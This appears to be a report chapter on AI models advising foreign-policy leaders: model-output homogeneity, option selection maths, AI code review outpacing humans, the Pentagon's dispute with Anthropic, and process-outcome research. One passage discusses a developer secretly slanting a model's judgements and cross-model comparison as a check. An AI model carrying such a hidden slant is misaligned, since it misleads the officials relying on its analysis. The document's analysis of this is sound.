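A long list of options is useful only if the options differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much AI answers vary by giving models 100 requests that each have many reasonable answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The main results cover 25 models, which each answered every request 50 times. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical ones.

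When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a phone case, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". If models' answers to policy questions are this similar, three ministries using models from three different suppliers might all submit the same escort plan in slightly different words.

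*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. A high score may therefore mean only that two texts are about the same thing. Still, pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs, so the models do seem to repeat ideas.

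Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons that appeared, 26 were only in answers that gave several metaphors. The 617 answers that gave only one metaphor had no more variety than if they had been split evenly between two ideas.

People might choose the river almost as often, since it is a very old metaphor. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

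They also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid clichés or to reject whatever most models would write. Across twelve topics, the best rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. So staff can probably get a model to repeat its most common option less often, but they may not get many new ones.

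Writing metaphors is very different from proposing foreign policy options, where facts rule out most of what a model might invent. But the results suggest trying, as a simple experiment, to ask a model for ten different options in one answer instead of one option ten times. Most of the rarer metaphors came from answers that listed several, though only five of the 15 models gave many of the rarer ones.

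### What is the best of thirty worth?

A leader usually picks one option, so a longer list helps only if its best option is better. Suppose the quality of options follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the options are independent, and the leader always spots the best one. On average, the best of 3 options will then be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 will be 2.04 above it.

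But options from similar models may be good or bad together. In the blockade decision, all thirty might assume that the hostile navy is bluffing, and if it isn't, they will all be worse than they look. Choosing among them can't fix a weakness they share. If the quality of any two options has correlation r, only a fraction 1 − r of the variance is specific to each option, and the gain from choosing becomes

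gain = √(1 − r) × gain with independent options

With r = 0.77, this gives √0.23 × 2.04 ≈ 0.98, only a little more than the 0.85 from three independent options and slightly less than the 1.03 from four.

The figure of 0.77 is Spiro's correlation between models' forecasting errors, which luck inflates. It is only a stand-in for the correlation in the quality of their options, which may be higher or lower. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* averaged each model's repeated estimates and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. At 0.83, the best of thirty options gains 0.84, almost exactly as much as the best of three independent options. At 0.65, it gains 1.21, between the gains from five and six independent options.

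A leader also can't always spot the best option, especially when reading quickly. Suppose the leader divides one hour equally among the options, which allows 20 minutes each for three options or 2 minutes each for thirty. Suppose also that after 20 minutes, the error in the leader's estimate of an option's quality has a variance of 1, equal to the variance in quality itself, and that after 2 minutes the error variance is 10. The gain is now v ÷ √(v + e), multiplied by 0.85 for three options or 2.04 for thirty, where v is the variance specific to each option and e is the variance of the leader's error.

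| Options | Gain if the leader always spots the best | Gain if the leader has one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 independent | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 30 independent | 2.04 | 0.62 |
| 3 correlated at 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 30 correlated at 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The reading speeds are invented, but the pattern is useful. Thirty options are always better than three for a leader with unlimited time, but for a leader with an hour, 27 extra independent options add almost nothing, and 27 extra correlated ones do slight harm. Three independent options the leader has studied are worth about four times as much as thirty correlated ones the leader has skimmed. A government should therefore put more effort into making its options different than into producing more of them.

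Skimming also makes the winning option look better than it is. If a leader skims thirty independent options, only about a tenth of the winner's apparent advantage would be real on average, compared with half if the leader studies three. The rest would be error, which could favor an option that a model has written persuasively.

### When output outruns checking

Software companies have already faced a similar flood of AI-written work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of finished changes to the company's code. A colleague would normally review each change before the company accepted it, much as a custodian-manager might check an option before the leader sees it. The data cover 802 developers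 and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

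Measured code quality did not get worse. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain.

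That study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Reviewers may therefore be struggling more with the amount some colleagues submit than with AI-written work in general.

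The company's experience is relevant to statecraft because it is good evidence of how organisations behave. When checking became the bottleneck, the company handed much of it to machines instead of slowing its output, and its official measure of success did not reflect the change. A government that counted how many options its staff considered could easily miss a similar change.

The reassuring results about quality apply less well to leaders' decisions. Programmers can test code before using it and quickly reverse a bad change, but a leader can't undo the decision to send a convoy once shots have been fired. The company also accepted most of its developers' changes, whereas a leader chooses only one option. And the company could ask more engineers to review changes, but a country has only one president or prime minister.

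### Four ways to keep the list short

The simplest remedy is a fixed number of options, perhaps four. This protects the leader's time and is easy to check. But it doesn't make the options good, and staff could fill three of the places with weak options meant to be rejected. Staff would also compete for the places, which would give power to whoever allocates them. Kennedy and Watts's rule that someone must justify each new study in writing would also help, because it would limit how many papers are written.

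Staff could also require the options to differ, and check this by asking what would have to be true for each option to be the best one. This is a better test than a similarity score, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that texts with different ideas often score above 0.8. An escort with two frigates and an escort with four both make sense if the navy is bluffing, so they should be listed as one option. Inspection of the cargoes by a neutral state makes sense if the navy wants a way to back down, and a longer route to another port makes sense if it intends to fight. This test addresses the correlation directly, because one wrong assumption would then spoil one option instead of all of them. However, requiring options to differ can push out a good option in favour of a strange one.

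A third remedy is to have a named official sponsor each option and answer questions about it. A model could still write the draft, but the sponsor would have to understand it well enough to defend it, and few officials will do that for more than one or two options a week. Kennedy and Watts wanted something similar. The departments' representatives on the review committee had said they had no authority to state their departments' positions, and the memo proposed that they arrive with a departmental position. It also warned that if departments did not help draft the options, Kissinger's staff would end up playing devil's advocate for them.

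Sponsorship has the same drawback that Destler saw in personal advocacy, because a leader who rejects an option also rejects the person behind it. It would also exclude any option that nobody dares to defend, as Hubert Humphrey's experience suggests. The custodian-manager could reserve one place for such an option and find an outsider who believes in it.

Finally, staff or a model could filter a long list. If the filter judges well, the leader gets much of the benefit of thirty options without having to read them all. But the filter then makes most of the choice. If the Crimson's account is right, Nixon's council never saw immediate withdrawal on its list because one man had removed it. A model used as a filter may also be least reliable where a leader most needs help. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers and found that models' ratings matched people's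 less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. A model is therefore more likely to misjudge an option that divides the cabinet.

Sponsorship and the test of assumptions seem the best pair of remedies, because they limit the number of options without giving one person or model control of the list. But no experiment has compared these remedies on real leaders, and a government with thirty drafts will still need some filtering. It can make the filter easier to check by describing each rejected option in one line and letting each principal restore one. If the principals keep restoring options that the leader then chooses, the custodian-manager should change the filter.

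## Does buying from several suppliers end the dependence?

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is the fullest public example of a government trying to get access to several AI models. In 2026 it decided that it had relied too heavily on one company's model, fell out with the company, and took about seven months to remove the model from its systems. It now has several suppliers, which protects it if one leaves, raises its prices or falls behind. But there is no public evidence that it uses their models to check one another's answers.

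### Four contracts, one model

In July 2025 the Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). This gave the Department four suppliers, but a contract alone does not put a model on a secret network. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company's top-secret clearance had taken 18 months of vetting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and, according to Vincent, called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

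Unclassified work had a similar problem. In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 2026, but the Department did not add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

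The Department believed that the law and the military's commanders should decide how it uses its tools. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing a missile attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

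Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the Department's operational expertise. He also offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a security risk or use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. The United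 States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Two courts and a pending request

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation, which relied on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model the Department had installed. Lin added that the Department was free to choose its own AI vendor.

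On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she thought this law required malicious intent too.

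Both rulings on the designations can stand because the laws differ, but the courts disagree about motive. Lin thought the Department was punishing speech, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief in support. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext, MeriTalk reports. They also warned that the ruling could deprive the government of access to advanced models and discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

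The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes such requests as usually unlikely to succeed, but gives this one a better chance than most.

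### What several suppliers protect against

While the lawsuits continued, the Department found replacements. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for its classified networks, saying that this would avoid "vendor lock". Newer companies told Reuters that the military now cleared them for secret data in under three months instead of 18 or more, according to The Indian Express. That may have been the most useful change, because a supplier that needs 18 months of vetting is no help when another leaves in the middle of a war. (The faster process might also check less.)

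Even so, the move was slow. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all the work on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, which had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still being used in Maven in late September, including for operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October, five weeks after the original deadline, the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

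The two accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said in October that the change had not hampered operations, though Palantir has an interest in saying so. Staff had told Reuters in the spring that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, whereas Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better".

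Whatever the exact date, the Department replaced a supplier during a war, and it could do so because other companies were willing to sell. Michael's other argument for several suppliers also holds up. The leading model changes often, and he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had come from a developer that fell behind.

Competition also limits what suppliers can charge. Anthropic had offered civilian agencies Claude for one dollar per user, an offer due to expire on 31 October 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the company's new agreement charges them by use, at a 40 per cent discount. An agency that has built its work around a one-dollar product can negotiate better if it can run the same work on ChatGPT.

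Foreign governments get less protection from buying several American models. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June and lifted them 18 days later. An ally that buys from four American companies could lose access to all four through one decision in Washington. The French service that Ulf Kristersson used alongside ChatGPT would protect Sweden better than a second American one.

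### Does anyone compare the answers?

To avoid relying on one pattern of judgement, the Department would have to put the same question to several models and examine where they differ. Its public statements instead describe choosing models to suit the mission. Michael said that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission", and gave Grok's speed as an example. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the aim of adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil was to match each model's strengths to specialised missions.

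Dividing tasks among suppliers is a sensible way to get work done, but each question still goes to only one model. If ChatGPT drafts the plans and Grok sorts the intercepts, nobody learns whether Grok would have flagged problems in the plan. In the blockade decision, the government would be paying for three models, but the leader would still receive only one model's assessment of whether the hostile navy was bluffing.

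The Department does compare models when it chooses between them. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June it was testing products from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. The Department also tested each new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with people's. These tests can show which model is best, but not whether two models make the same mistakes, unless someone also compares their wrong answers. The Department may make that comparison in secret, and intelligence agencies would have good reason not to publicize it.

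Ordinary users of GenAI.mil would find cross-checking tedious. One official told Vincent in September that the platform had no API, the connection that lets one program send questions to another. Without it, an analyst would have to paste each question into three chat windows and compare the answers manually. Few people will do that when they are tired, especially if the first answer looks reasonable.

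The Department's argument against Anthropic is a good reason to make models easier to compare. The Department told the California court that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. Any developer could do that, and the Department can't rule it out by reading a contract. If a new version of one model began to judge every escort mission too dangerous while the others did not change, regular comparisons would reveal the change, but they would not reveal a slant that all the developers shared.

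### What the suppliers still share

Seven agreements do not mean seven independent models. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, for example, mainly run other companies' software in their data centres. If three models all run on one company's cloud, a failure there makes all three unavailable at once. Moving one of them to another cloud would reduce that risk, which adding a fourth model to the same cloud would not do.

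Maven is a bigger concern for the quality of advice. Google withdrew from Project Maven, from which the platform grew, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers paid to develop the platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The Department could replace Claude inside Maven, but replacing Maven itself would mean moving the data and software and changing the habits of everyone who uses it.

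A platform like this also influences what information every model receives. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage, which then go to language models that help identify possible targets. The technology has also helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. If the platform's search misses an intercept about the blockading fleet, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok will all miss it, however differently they reason. Some American allies also share intelligence with Washington through Maven, so even an ally's report may be a less independent source than it looks.

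Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to maintain and oversee these data systems, while still buying commercial products where that saves money. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper first step would be to give one team the original material and a model outside Maven, and have the team answer some of the same questions.

The suppliers also work under similar contract terms. An "any lawful use" clause in every contract means that no supplier can object to a use the Department considers legal. The Department would reply that this is right, since the government answers to voters and a company doesn't. But the government's own lawyers then mainly decide what is lawful, and suppliers no longer provide an outside check.

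### What does excluding a supplier cost?

The direct loss of independent judgement may be small. If the errors of four developers' models are as correlated as those Spiro measured, losing one model changes almost nothing. If the correlation were only 0.2, losing one would lower the effective number of advisers from 2.5 to 2.1, which a leader might notice. Nobody has published the correlation for the current models on military questions. The Department may have gained from the exchange, because an earlier version of Grok stood out from the other major developers' models in Aitchison's forecasting tests, though those tests did not include Claude.

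The ruling covers only defence work, so Claude remains available elsewhere in the government. By Anthropic's count, around 500 federal, state and local organisations use it. If the State Department used Claude while the Pentagon used ChatGPT, the principals might hear a wider range of views than if everyone had the same model. That variety would result from litigation, not design, though. The ban also covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, so an outside red team hired by the Pentagon could not use Claude to attack a plan that ChatGPT had helped to write.

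There is only weak evidence that excluding the supplier with the most restrictions would leave a more aggressive set of advisers. In the foreign-policy test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, older versions of Claude and of OpenAI's model were both reluctant to choose force, and the Pentagon still buys from OpenAI. A supplier's rules on how customers may use a model are a poor guide to what the model will advise.

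Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented Claude from advising on the blockade. Its terms allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, which is the work that several models could usefully check. The Department could have used other models for weapons and kept Claude as a second reader. Lin found nothing in the record to show what less drastic measures the Department had considered. The Department's best answer is that a supplier it can't trust with weapons might also slant its analysis. That would be a reason not to rely on Claude alone, but the Department doesn't have to trust a second reader as long as someone compares its answers with those of the other models.

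The greater harm may be that other suppliers stop warning buyers about their models' limits. Anthropic told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular job, and the customer excluded it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models are unfit for some task, and that developers warn about 80 per cent of the unfit ones and, out of caution, 10 per cent of the fit ones. A model that arrives without a warning then has an 18 per cent chance of being unfit. If fear of exclusion cuts those warning rates to 20 and 5 per cent, the chance rises to 46 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent chance for any model. Hegseth remarked that other vendors had never raised such concerns, but that may be because they had better models, held different views on surveillance or wanted the contract.

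A developer can also warn that its model is unreliable in order to win an argument about policy, and the Department suspected Anthropic of doing that. The Department could separate technical warnings from policy arguments by requiring every supplier, as a condition of sale, to list the tasks on which its model fails and provide the test results. The Department would still decide how to use the model, and suppliers could report failures without risking their contracts.

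## Do better decision processes produce better foreign-policy outcomes?

Suppliers can publish test results for tasks such as finding errors in a plan, but such tests cannot show whether a government would handle a blockade better by consulting three models and sealing its analysts' forecasts than by asking a single chatbot. The case for these safeguards rests on the assumption that process quality, meaning how well officials prepared a decision, affects how the decision turns out.

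Studies of past crises mostly support the assumption that better decision processes produce better outcomes. But they cover few cases, and the people who judged the decision processes knew how each case had ended. A government that wants better evidence about AI advice will have to get it from judgements that are smaller and more frequent than decisions about war.

### Why is it hard to measure?

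Luck hides much of the benefit of good preparation. Suppose a careful government's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and a careless government's plans succeed 55 per cent of the time. If each faces one crisis, the careful government will do better only about 32 per cent of the time, and the careless one about 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise they will get the same result.

Nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected options, either. If the leader sends the convoy and the hostile navy holds its fire, no one learns whether sanctions would have opened the port at less risk.

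People also disagree about what a good outcome is. Renshon and Renshon, in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2008), recount George's point that policymakers can't use "the national interest" to rank options until someone specifies the goals within it. If an escort reopens the port but loses the government an ally, the treasury may call it a success and the foreign ministry a failure.

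Hindsight affects which evidence people collect as well as how they judge it. After a disaster, investigators search the files for ignored warnings, but few people do so after a success. The published record of a failure therefore tends to contain more mistakes than that of a success, even if the preparation was no worse.

A difficult crisis can also damage both the process and the outcome. Renshon and Renshon describe a 1993 experiment by Mann and Tan, who gave two groups the same time for a task but told one to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences. If the most frightening crises rush advisers and also end badly for other reasons, poor process will accompany poor outcomes even without causing them.

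Even the process can be hard to observe. In 2004 a commission led by two members of George W. Bush's cabinet recommended tighter limits on travel and spending in Cuba, and Bush adopted several of its proposals. Haney thinks the policy came from the president and a few advisers, and that the commission only made the process look inclusive. A researcher who counted the departments involved would have rated this process highly.

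### Nineteen crises and a dispute about one of them

The best-known attempt to measure the link is by Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, who examined how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They looked for seven symptoms of poor process, taken from Irving Janis's work on groupthink:

- considering too few options
- considering too few goals
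- failing to examine the risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting the information in a biased way
- never returning to options rejected early on
- making no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for what to do if it failed

Outside experts rated each outcome by its effect on American interests and on international conflict. Herek and colleagues found that crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

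A study of nineteen cases can detect only a strong relationship. A correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and even then its size is very uncertain. For example, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.83, so process could explain anywhere from about 4 per cent to more than two-thirds of the variation in outcomes.

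The choice of symptoms also matters, because Janis developed his theory from cases whose outcomes he already knew. According to a table in Esser's review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis found groupthink in the Bay of Pigs, Korea, Pearl Harbor and Vietnam, but not in the Marshall Plan or the Cuban missile crisis. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller complain that people continued to treat groupthink, in its original form, as a defect to guard against, despite problems with the theory and the research.

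In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), the political scientist David Welch challenged the study's account of the Cuban missile crisis, its best-documented case. By then, scholars could read transcripts of some of the meetings that Kennedy had secretly recorded. Welch argued that new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same journal issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

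Rescoring one crisis out of 19 would probably not remove a strong correlation. But if the sources were inadequate for the crisis that historians knew best, they may well have been worse for some of the other 18. Random scoring errors would not undermine the main finding, because they usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. However, if historians recorded a larger share of the mistakes in failures than in successes, the scoring errors would depend on the outcome and could account for part of the correlation.

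Better archives would do less to settle the dispute over criteria. According to Renshon and Renshon, George later argued that a sound decision doesn't always require a thorough search through the options. His example was also the missile crisis, in which Kennedy steered his advisers away from an accommodating response because a careful early analysis had already found serious drawbacks in it. Under Janis's criteria, failing to reconsider a rejected option is a symptom of poor decision-making, but George thought a leader with little time could legitimately direct the group to the questions on which he needed help.

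### Thirty-one more decisions

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. Almost all came after the crises in the first study, so they provide a fairly independent test. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the outcomes, while the researchers scored the process from case histories, using written definitions.

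Schafer and Crichlow divided the possible influences on outcomes into the situation, the structure of the group and the way it processed information. In Janis's theory, the structural causes of groupthink include a group's isolation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial and a lack of methodical procedures. They found that group structure and information processing were both significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict. The situation made very little difference to outcomes or to how well the group handled information.

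This is the most encouraging result in the research for anyone designing an advisory system, because a government can change its procedures even though it can't choose which crises it faces. It also counts against the explanation that hard crises worsen both process and outcome. But with 31 cases, "very little difference" may mean a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. Having different people rate outcomes and process was an improvement, but those rating process still read histories written by people who knew how the crises ended.

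A process score can also omit which advisers took part. Jost and colleagues found that hawkish groups of advisers were associated with more conflictual decisions. If hawks also stop looking for alternatives sooner, some of the conflict that a process study attributes to a poor search may come from their preference for force. Burke and Greenstein's close comparison of two presidents avoids some of the crudeness of scoring, but it has only two cases.

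More process may not always be better, either. In *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues compared outstanding government executives with others and found that the outstanding ones valued decisiveness more. They suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. They had not set out to study this, and what executives say they value may differ from what they do. But Mintz and Wayne also place good group decision-making towards the middle of a range from conformity to disunity. A count of Janis's symptoms would not detect a group that considered many options but failed to choose one.

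### Do groups correct hawkish biases?

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can assign people at random and give them all the same crisis. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on tendencies that can push leaders towards conflict. People may think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. They may assume that harm was intentional when it could have been an accident, and they may take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In the blockade decision, these tendencies could lead advisers to reject a reasonable offer, read a collision as an attack, or escalate after losing a ship.

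Groups showed these biases about as much as individuals did. Neither giving the group a leader nor letting its members decide as equals significantly reduced them. More diverse groups were about as biased as the others. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea".

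The earlier experiments, in which organised argument improved decisions, compared groups that sought consensus with groups that argued. Kertzer and colleagues compared groups with individuals, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict those experiments. Both sets of results suggest that adding people to a meeting is a weak safeguard unless they are also given different information or a reason to challenge each other. The same may be true of adding models, especially if they all treat an adversary's offer as suspect.

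These results make it unwise to assume that a well-run National Security Council would succeed merely because several people took part. But the experimental groups had no intelligence agencies or days of staff work to draw on, so such a council might not fail in the same way.

### How many crises would it take?

Suppose a better advisory system raised the share of good outcomes from 50 to 65 per cent. This would be an enormous benefit, perhaps including several avoided wars. To detect it, researchers would need to compare enough decisions under each system. They usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number needed in each group is roughly

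n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square brackets contain the variation due to luck in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the improvement. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 decisions in each group, or 340 in all.

Herek and colleagues studied 19 crises from a 30-year period. At that rate, collecting 340 would take more than 500 years. Even if those 19 were only a fifth of the relevant crises, it would take more than a century. Researchers would also have to assign the advisory system at random, and no president is likely to agree to that in a crisis.

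With 19 crises divided between good and poor process, a simple comparison of success rates would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a real improvement of about 15 percentage points. The observed difference would have to be about 45 points, three times the real one, to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The historical studies have a milder form of this problem because they used graded scores, which get more information from each case than a count of successes.

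Researchers could make better use of the existing archives by studying ordinary decisions. Jost and colleagues identified more than 2,500 decisions in their records of presidential meetings. Researchers could score how well each was prepared from its transcript, without looking up the outcome. That would supply enough cases and reduce hindsight bias, at least for decisions that aren't famous. But presidents may prepare more carefully for some kinds of decision than others, and this method would not solve that problem.

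### Twelve papers on AI

Research on AI in foreign policy has hardly started to address these questions. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Five concerned real-world statecraft, including the wargame set near Taiwan that compared experts with GPT models. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

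The true number is probably higher than five. Pozniak and Sania's count leaves out the foreign-policy benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, although they cite it elsewhere in their paper. They checked 500 papers that their search would have excluded and found none that belonged. If those 500 were a random sample, the search could still have missed as many as 470 of the nearly 79,000 papers it excluded. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may also have secret evaluations. But their conclusion that the public evidence is thin would still hold even if they had missed a few dozen papers.

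They argue that foreign policy is hard to test as a whole because the possible moves are almost unlimited, adversaries hide what they want, and officials disagree about what would count as success. So they recommend testing smaller tasks and leaving a human official responsible for combining the results. Researchers could test whether a model identifies every party to a dispute, detects signs of escalation, offers options that include a peaceful one, finds ambiguous clauses in a draft agreement, or tracks whether the parties keep to it. Where possible, the tests would compare people alone, a model alone, and people using a model.

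This is a sensible way to begin, because researchers can check whether a model preserved a caveat far more easily than whether it gave good advice about a war. But a system can pass every small test and still fail as a whole. In the reported incident with the Chinese ship, the chatbot would probably have scored well on a test of formatting alone. At least some tests therefore need to trace a claim from the original document to the page the leader reads.

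### What could a government measure?

Forecasts are the easiest part of advice to score. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over many questions, and lower is better.

Suppose a navy fires in two of ten standoffs. A forecaster who says 20 per cent every time gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Those forecasts match the overall frequency exactly but do not help the leader tell a dangerous standoff from a safe one. Another forecaster says 60 per cent before the two shootings and 10 per cent before the eight quiet standoffs, and scores 0.04. The Brier score rewards both honest probabilities and the ability to tell cases apart.

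It can't score a forecast about something the leader decided not to do. Other measures can cover parts of the advice that forecasts miss.

| Measure | How to take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy | Average the Brier scores on questions that events will settle within months | Covers only what happens under the chosen policy |
| Options missed | Have experts list the reasonable options beforehand, then count how many are absent from the leader's page | The experts may miss a good option too |
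| Assumptions caught | Plant false assumptions in plans, then count detections and false alarms | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
| Dissent preserved | Ask someone who has read only the final page who disagreed, how strongly and why | Doesn't show whether the dissenter was right |
| Randomised wargames | Assign teams by lot to different kinds of advice and compare their decisions | Expensive, and the result depends on the umpires' assumptions |

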